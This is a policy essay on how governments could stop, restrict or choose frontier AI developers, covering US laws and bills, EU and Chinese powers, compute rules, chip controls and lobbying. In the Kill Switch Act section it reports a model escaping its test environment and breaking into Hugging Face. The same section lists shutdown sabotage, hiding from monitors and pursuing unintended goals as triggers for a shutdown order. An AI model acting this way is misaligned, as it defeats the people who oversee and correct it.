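Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to drop its conditions. The government would have a better case for demanding the existing model on new terms than for demanding a new one trained to refuse less, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. But the rules also let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such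 a term. A company normally has days or weeks to answer an order. Deliberate refusal is a crime, but a court order to comply would probably matter more than the maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

A less noticed part of the Act comes closer to letting the president choose who runs frontier AI. It allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the need cannot reasonably be met another way. Anthropic expects demand for AI to exceed the available compute, so the first finding might not be hard to make. A president could then try to order cloud companies to give their chips to one developer before another. No president has tried this, and the excluded developer would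 sue.

### Review before release

Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked several agencies to design a way to review frontier models before release. A White House official said the agencies had finished by the 1 August deadline, but the government had not published the text when *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) appeared on 6 August. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to show the authorities new models in advance.

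The review is voluntary, so the order doesn't let an official block a release, but it does give the government early knowledge of what a model can do. An official who dislikes the results can still use a different law, as Commerce did that same month with its export-control letter.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 would make such a review compulsory. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system commercially without complying with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. This requirement would be closer to a licence than anything in current federal law, because the government could act before a system had any customers.

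### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop a model's inference, cut off its users or shut it down completely. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Earlier that month, a model that OpenAI was testing had got out of its test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

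The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of compute, at cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that one of four things has happened outside testing:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
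- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
- The system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would have to comply as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

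The bill's text confirms the reported fine of up to $20 million for each day that a company violates an emergency order. Other violations would cost up to $2 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, and the quarter had 92 days:

$17,000 million ÷ 92 ≈ $185 million a day

$20 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 11%

Anthropic could therefore pay the maximum fine and keep about 89% of its revenue, before its other costs. A company that just met the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day, so the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. The fine would deter the richest developers least. It would also come only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The stronger threat is that the Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance. Executives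 who disobeyed the order could be jailed for contempt.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that the bill would build a weakness into systems that banks and power grids may come to depend on. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw in 1994. The comparison seems weak, because developers can already switch off their own hosted models, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill would not give officials their own switch. CyberScoop also raises a fairer worry, that the bill would make foreign governments even less willing to rely on American AI.

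CyberScoop also argues that the exemption for testing excludes the incidents that prompted the bill. That may be too strong, since the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company is no longer in one. But the OpenAI model may still fall outside the bill, which covers companies that sell access to "such technology", because it had no customers at the time. If a court applied those words to each model separately, the bill would not cover a developer that kept its most capable system entirely for its own use. Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

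The Act probably wouldn't have authorised the June shutdown of Fable 5 either. Officials were worried that people would misuse the model, whereas the bill is mostly about models that act against their developers' intentions.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, so no firm could legally run it. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise some of today's AI.

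Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That may help Lieu, Sanders and Casar if they try again. However, Trump could veto a bill, and they would then need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him.

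### Owning part or all of a developer

A government that owned an AI developer could direct the developer's systems from inside the firm. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize a developer outright, but that public ownership has already begun in smaller ways. The US government has bought a stake in the chip maker Intel, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and India may take a small share of the developer Sarvam AI.

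A small stake gives a government little control unless the shares carry special rights. At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation appoints the directors, so a 5% shareholder could not replace them. But when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. The government had leverage because it could have blocked a foreign takeover, and it would have less over an American developer that wasn't for sale.

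Kalash warns that a state with money in an AI company may hesitate to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. He wants a separate public fund to hold any shares, with little or no voting power. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but the state would give up most of the control that ownership could bring.

An American president needs authority from Congress to take over a whole company. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). The Defense Production Act originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. A section of the 1948 draft law still allows a president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods.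 The section covers "articles or materials", and it is an open question whether an AI model counts as either.

Even with such authority, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. Courts usually set compensation at the property's market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so the government would probably have to pay for secret model weights as well as buildings and chips. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was nearly a fifth of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year.

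The duty to compensate doesn't necessarily delay a seizure, because the government can leave the owner to sue for the money afterwards. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, and Congress set the terms of payment three months later, based on what the railways had earned in the three previous years. Wilson could keep the railways running with their existing staff, but a nationalised AI developer would be harder to keep running because its engineers would be free to resign. An order to stop running a dangerous model would be much cheaper for the government than nationalisation, because courts don't usually treat a safety restriction as a taking that requires compensation.

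### The European Union's powers over models sold in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including foreign developers. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The top fine in the American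 bill would reach that amount in roughly 100 days.

The Commission will probably move more slowly than the US Commerce Department did in June. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requiring any measures, and it must let the developer respond before fining it. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which have not yet had time to rule on these powers.

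National data-protection authorities have moved faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. In January 2025, the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered a block anyway, but it had much less influence over DeepSeek, which had no office in Italy and little to lose there.

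A developer that received a withdrawal order could keep running the model for users outside the EU. It might also be able to keep using the model internally, because the Act's preamble exempts models used purely for a company's own work, provided that the work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. This exemption, which resembles the gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, could matter a great deal if the first AGI spent its early months doing research for its developer.

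### The party-state's hold over Chinese firms

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. They must first assess its security, including whether its answers respect "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Companies don't need to register models they use only internally.

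Chinese officials have many other ways to influence a company. Private firms with at least three Communist Party members are supposed to have a party branch, and the state sometimes takes small "golden shares" in technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Officials can also decide which hardware a firm buys. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with state funding to remove foreign AI chips if construction was less than 30% complete.

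The best-known case of the Chinese state overruling a powerful owner is Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. About ten days later, regulators summoned him and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's sale of some $34 billion in shares, two days before it was due. In 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from over 50% to about 6%. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause. But no court stopped or delayed the decision, and Ma's majority of the votes didn't protect him. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but a company would be unlikely to win against the party leadership on a question of national importance.

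This gives the Chinese government fuller power to choose among its own developers than the US government has. Chinese developers can't use the courts to delay a decision, and officials don't have to find a statute that authorises it.

### Permits, electricity and local bans

Towns, counties and states have the powers most directly tied to location. A data centre needs suitably zoned land, building permits, permits for backup generators and a connection to the electricity grid. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data-centre project that required the city to annex the land. That month St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year pause on applications for new data centres.

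Courts often review such decisions. Also in August 2025, a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning of about 2,100 acres in Prince William County, where developers planned dozens of data centres, because the county had not given the public proper notice. A few residents can therefore delay one of the largest projects in the world. But developers can often go elsewhere, and sometimes they don't need to. After Tucson's vote, the developers went ahead with plans for the same site under the county's authority, without having the city annex it.

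These powers usually apply only to new buildings. American law generally lets an owner continue a lawful use after the zoning changes, so a town can't easily close a working data centre by rezoning the site. Local officials also judge projects on matters such as noise, water and land use. They seldom know which developer will use the chips, and a town that refused a permit because it disliked a particular AI company would risk a lawsuit.

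Grid operators can have more effect because a data centre needs their electricity every day. The Irish grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in early 2022. In December 2025 the regulator replaced this freeze with a rule that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres that draw at least 75 megawatts, to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid is short of power. The law is meant to prevent blackouts and applies regardless of which model a data centre runs. But utilities could use the same equipment if the state later passed a law allowing disconnection for other reasons.

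American states can also regulate developers directly. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI oversight laws, according to Lieu's office. These laws mainly require developers to be open about risks, and they can apply to a company with no data centre in the state.

### Which powers depend on location

| Power | What it depends on | Could it stop a system that is already running? |
|---|---|---|
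| Zoning and building permits | Where the machines stand | Rarely |
| Control of the electricity grid | Where the machines stand | Yes, along with everything else in the building |
| Seizure of a data centre | Where the machines stand | Yes |
| Nationalisation of a developer | Where the firm is registered | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Whether the firm is within US jurisdiction | Not usually; it mainly compels supply |
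| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Whether the firm is within US jurisdiction | Yes |
| Chinese party-state's authority | Where the firm and its owners are based | Yes |
| Pentagon exclusion | Sales to the military and its contractors | Only in military work |
| EU AI Act | Sales in the EU | Yes, for European customers |
| Chinese model registration | Services offered to the public in China | Yes, for the Chinese public |

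The three powers that depend on a data centre's location are poorly suited to choosing between developers. Local officials can delay a new data centre and a grid operator can cut power to an existing one, but neither can easily stop one company's model while leaving another's running in the same building. A government that seized the site could do so, if it had people who could operate the machines. The powers that can single out a developer depend mostly on where the developer is registered or where it sells, so an American developer would not escape American law just by moving its machines abroad.

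## Checking whether a firm could move or manage with less compute

To escape the American government's reach, a developer would have to move its headquarters, its machines and many of its staff to another country, or use so little compute that officials would have trouble detecting it. Some firms have already done parts of this. Chinese developers rent machines abroad, and several firms have published models that nobody can withdraw.

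### Rebuilding a large site abroad

Suppose a developer loses a data centre with one gigawatt of total power and builds a replacement in another country. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost in late 2025 at $29 billion. Based on the breakdown in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), about $20 billion of that would pay for computing hardware and the other $9 billion for the land, the building, and its electrical and cooling equipment. About 770 megawatts would reach the computing equipment, slightly less than at Stargate Abilene.

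The replacement would cost Anthropic about five months' revenue at its third-quarter rate, which a firm of its size could probably raise. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to getting more frontier compute.

Time is the bigger problem. At the American sites that Epoch AI tracked, builders needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. These figures exclude the time spent beforehand finding land and negotiating for electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record grows about elevenfold in two years, so a developer that spent two years replacing the world's largest site with one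 of equal capacity would end up with less than a tenth of the new record.

In June 2026 Anthropic took its models offline within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter. A firm that started to move only after such a letter would go out of business, or at least fall behind the frontier, long before its new data centre was ready.

Many countries could power one such site, but few could power several. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the American grid, 2.5% of China's and 90% of Britain's. A one-gigawatt site would therefore use about 3% of Britain's load, and five would use about 15%.

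The developer might also need American permission to get the chips. Since November 2026 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for companies with American headquarters, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape American law would lose that exemption. Getting chips in Western Europe would be easier, because the same rule rescinded a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing, but the Commerce Department could still send a letter requiring a licence for one particular firm.

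Moving the model would be legally risky too. Sending the weights to a foreign company is an export in the ordinary sense, and the June order's control over weights was its most legally secure part. The government also has some power over American engineers who work abroad. In October 2022 it restricted the help Americans could give to advanced chip-making in China, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. A similar rule for AI developers would force many researchers to choose between their employer and their country.

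A government may still try to apply its rules to a firm that has moved abroad, as China did with Manus, an AI company that began there and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy the company that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

A firm that spread its machines, staff and legal entities over several countries for years before any dispute would be much better placed than one that waited for an order. It would still be subject to the new host state's police and courts, and having just broken with Washington, it would have few other places to go. It might accept that dependence if the host wanted an AI industry badly enough to leave the firm alone.

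### Renting machines at a distance

A developer can get foreign compute much faster by renting existing machines. Chinese firms do this because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in South-East Asia.

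American law long did little to stop this, because the Commerce Department didn't treat renting out computing power as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department license remote access to controlled equipment in the same way as exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill, S. 3519. As of early December the Senate hadn't passed either version. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which nearly always becomes law, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* doesn't list the Remote Access Security Act among them. If Congress doesn't pass the Act before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

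Some of its content may become law anyway. One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to it on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres.

The Commerce Department has also gone ahead without the Act. Its rule of 19 November on renting compute to companies from China and certain other countries applies above about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A deal like INF Tech's would be at least three times that threshold. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres and covers access through intermediaries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it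 also applies to chips already in place, so a foreign operator that starts renting chips to a Chinese developer years after buying them needs permission then. Jones Day reports that operators that already have such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute to regulate rentals. But the rule covers the use of physical chips, which are clearly goods under export law, so the government has a better argument here than it had for restricting access to a chatbot in June.

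Enforcement abroad will depend partly on host states. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia would then know much more about who runs what on its territory, whether or not it shared the information with Washington.

The American rule applies based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so renting through a subsidiary in a third country makes no legal difference. An American developer that moved abroad wouldn't fall under the present rule unless it went to one of the listed countries. But the department could write a similar rule for it or put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods.

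### Training with less compute

Most of these obstacles would matter less if a developer could train a frontier model on a small number of chips. Many regulators have assumed that developers can't, and use the number of calculations in training to decide which models deserve attention. Biden's revoked order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

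On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and outsiders had assumed that training took far more operations, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned the same day that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

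The disclosure worried people who want international agreements based on monitoring compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) asks whether unmonitored computers might already be enough to train dangerous models. A reader replied that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10^26. That seems a fair reading, but a model only slightly behind the best one can now fall below the threshold American officials chose in 2023.

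The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that puts the results of many different tests on a single scale. With such a scale, researchers can compare models from different years that never took the same test, and see how much training compute each needed to reach a given score. Their estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with far fewer two years later:

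10^26 ÷ (6 × 6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24, or about 3 × 10^24

A run of 10^26 operations occupies roughly 38,000 to 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The later run would need about 1,100 to 1,700 for the same period. Including their servers, those chips would draw about 1.3 to 2 megawatts, and analysts looking for large cooling towers on satellite images would probably not notice them. A customer renting the chips would still exceed the American rental threshold of 750 H100s, so a cloud company that kept proper records would know about the rental.

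The sixfold figure is uncertain. CNAS earlier projected that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of 1,000 in five years, or about fourfold a year, even including savings from cheaper chips. If the compute needed fell at that rate, the same run would take about 6 × 10^24 operations after two years, about twice as many as at the sixfold rate.

Small developers may also benefit less than the average suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. To the extent that progress works like this, a firm with few chips would save less compute than a leader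 even if it used the same methods. It would also have to learn those methods, and leading developers keep many of them secret.

Sastry and colleagues argued that the leaders can use the same savings to build more capable models. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, then after two years a developer that still uses 10^26 operations gets a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 with the old methods. Large amounts of compute therefore remain a fairly good guide to who has the best system, but they don't reliably show who has a particular dangerous ability.

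Training the final model also takes only a small part of a leading developer's compute. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a run of 10^26 operations would have occupied only 3% to 5% of them for three months, leaving the rest for experiments, other training runs and paying customers. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. Post-training, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant, rose from about 5% to a projected 55%.

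Kaplan's figures show how much that later stage can add. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Faisal reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. A firm without the compute for many experiments would struggle to find such improvements before its rivals, even if each final training run needed little.

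### Running copies and publishing weights

Chips training a model have to exchange results continually as they adjust the same set of weights, so developers put them close together with very fast connections. Inference is much easier to spread across buildings. A few dozen chips can hold one copy of a large model and answer a request without waiting for any other copy, so a developer can run a hundred copies in one building or spread them across a hundred. Spreading them out costs more and makes them harder to maintain, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

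No single host state can then stop the service by closing one site. But ten thousand copies at 36 chips each would still need 360,000 chips, more than the 220,000 in Colossus 1. A developer would have to find that many chips, and the companies that owned them would know who was paying.

Existing rules mostly don't cover inference. *Beyond Training*, a September study by Ansari (2026), found that the EU's threshold and Biden's revoked one both count the operations used in training and put no duties on inference. The study rated 20 ways of governing inference, such as monitoring how customers use a model, verifying which model a company is running, and cutting off access, and found that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. But the ratings rest on evidence from four vendors, and a second rater checked only seven of the 20.

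These tools work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None was good enough against a highly capable company backed by a state. Rules on inference could therefore apply broadly inside a country whose cloud companies comply, but they would mostly not reach beyond its borders. They also leave out people who run models on their own machines.

Once a firm has published a model's weights and people in many countries have downloaded them, no single state can ever withdraw the model. A host state could close every data centre on its territory without affecting the copies elsewhere. It can still forbid local companies to offer the model and punish those that do. American export rules give officials little help, because they generally exempt technology that anyone can freely obtain.

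A developer that publishes its model's weights escapes others' power to stop the model but also loses its own power to direct it, because users can remove the built-in safeguards. Ansari notes that safeguards on the platform that serves the model can survive such changes, but a user with enough chips doesn't need the platform. Publishing the weights also makes it harder to charge for the model, so frontier firms have a strong reason to keep their best weights private.

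In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by months. Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that Chinese models have consistently lagged by months on general benchmarks. So if an American official restricts a new model, there is a limited time before people abroad can run something similar without anyone's permission.

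### China's own capacity

China is the only country outside the United States with its own leading developers, its own large cloud companies and a growing supply of its own chips. Its largest data centres are still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of the biggest, in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It had 170 megawatts of IT power and had cost about $6.4 billion. Colossus 2 has roughly two and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt.

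Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, the largest American site will have grown more than fourfold by then.

Qian argues that China's binding limit is its supply of advanced chips and memory, which extra power plants can't replace. Electricity isn't holding China back, as it generates about twice as much as the United States, though industry uses most of it. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), but each is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Huawei about 1%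 of Nvidia's output that year.

An American developer that moved to China to escape US government control would find little spare compute there and a government with even fewer legal limits on its power. China matters more because it has its own developers, which the US government can't order to stop. The US can slow them by withholding chips and, since November, by restricting the compute they rent. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones, which makes those developers somewhat less dependent on Nvidia.

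Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips than their American rivals. This is probably the best real-world evidence that a firm can manage with less compute, but it is imperfect because they also rent Nvidia chips abroad, and American developers have accused some of them of training on the outputs of American models. A firm that follows the frontier this way needs another firm to do the expensive exploration first.

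### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want to put the controls inside the chips, where they would work whichever country the data centre was in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for governing compute. The simplest, such as using cloud companies' billing records, already exist and need no new hardware.

The more ambitious proposals would let a chip count its own calculations and stop when it reached a limit. In one design, each chip contains thousands of security circuits with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence to continue. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case around the chip, where it inspects all the instructions and data going in and out. That would be easier to protect physically,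 but nobody has established how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. Engineers built those to find faults, though, and the review considers them the weakest protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, including counting calculations on the chip and proving what a training run did, are also the least developed. One estimate in the review allows 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. On that schedule, if work began in 2026, the chips would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. By then, chip-making may be less concentrated in a few companies, which would make it harder for governments to insist on a common design.

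Chips sold before then would lack the controls, but this problem would shrink as newer chips were added. If the world's AI compute tripled every year, the chips in use today would provide only a ninth of it after two years.

Congress is close to requiring a more modest measure through the Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that leaders have agreed to add to the defence bill. The act is meant to reduce smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, a senator who supports it, wants exported chips to carry a tag that shows which country they are in, Eastland reports. This would help officials find chips but wouldn't let them turn the chips off. The Semiconductor Industry Association still calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", in a warning quoted by Townhall.

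In the same column, a former congressman raises a commercial objection. In 1998 Congress put communications satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. Buyers of AI chips might similarly look for ones that the US government can't track or disable. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for the long run, but for the next few years foreign buyers would have trouble finding enough substitutes for Nvidia's chips, if Epoch AI is right about Huawei's output.

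If the stronger controls ever worked, whoever issued the licences could stop a chip in Texas, Portugal or Malaysia without the host state's help. A government could then choose who runs frontier AI almost regardless of where the chips are. The licensing keys would also become a target for hackers and hostile governments, because anyone who stole them could disable a great many computers at once.

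### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where satellites can collect sunlight almost continuously and would face no objections from neighbours. Experiments so far have been tiny. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip. Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Google's researchers think launch prices could fall enough by the mid-2030s that such a system would cost roughly as much as the energy for a data centre on the ground. Until then, a developer that needs a million H100-equivalents will have to run them on Earth.

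Satellites are subject to law even though they are outside every state's territory. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has registered a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities.

A shipowner can register a ship in Panama with few other ties to the country, but satellite operators have less freedom. Under the Registration Convention, only a "launching state" can register a spacecraft, meaning a state that launches it, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one registers it. A developer that moved to Luxembourg and bought a launch from Florida would still need the United States to agree before Luxembourg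 could register the satellite. American companies also need a licence from their own government to launch from another country.

If an American firm moved its data centres into orbit, there would be no foreign host state, so the United States would have more exclusive authority over them than it has over an American data centre in Abu Dhabi. If the firm refused an order, enforcing it would be harder because police could not go and disconnect the machines. Officials would have to take over the firm's control centre, close the ground stations, or withdraw the firm's permission to use radio frequencies.

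Other governments would have even less control. They could ban local use of the service and its receivers, but many Iranians use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, even though Iran has banned it.

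## Judging how far money and access shape government decisions

The US government has the power to stop a frontier developer from offering a model, and used it in June 2026. One objection is that firms' influence will often lead officials to leave such powers unused, or to use them on behalf of a favoured firm. Large political donations, often cited as evidence for this, show only that a firm tried to influence officials. Testing the claim properly means examining particular decisions to establish what the firm wanted beforehand, what its opponents wanted, what officials did, and whether they would have done the same without the firm's influence.

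Firms give money to politicians who already agree with them, so the hardest thing to establish is what officials would have done anyway. An official who changes course after hearing from a firm is better evidence of influence than one who already agreed. Any assessment of influence also has to include decisions that firms lost, because counting only their wins would make any lobby look unbeatable. Looking at decisions will still miss some influence because, as the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962, powerful groups can keep a question from coming up for decision at all.

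### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

American companies can't donate directly to candidates for federal office, but they and their owners can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. A donor may hope to change who wins, or to make sitting legislators fear becoming the next target.

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) describes their donors.

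| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by one part of the network |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (two races not yet called) | 10 of 17 |

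Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it, so its higher win rate doesn't mean it persuaded more voters. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

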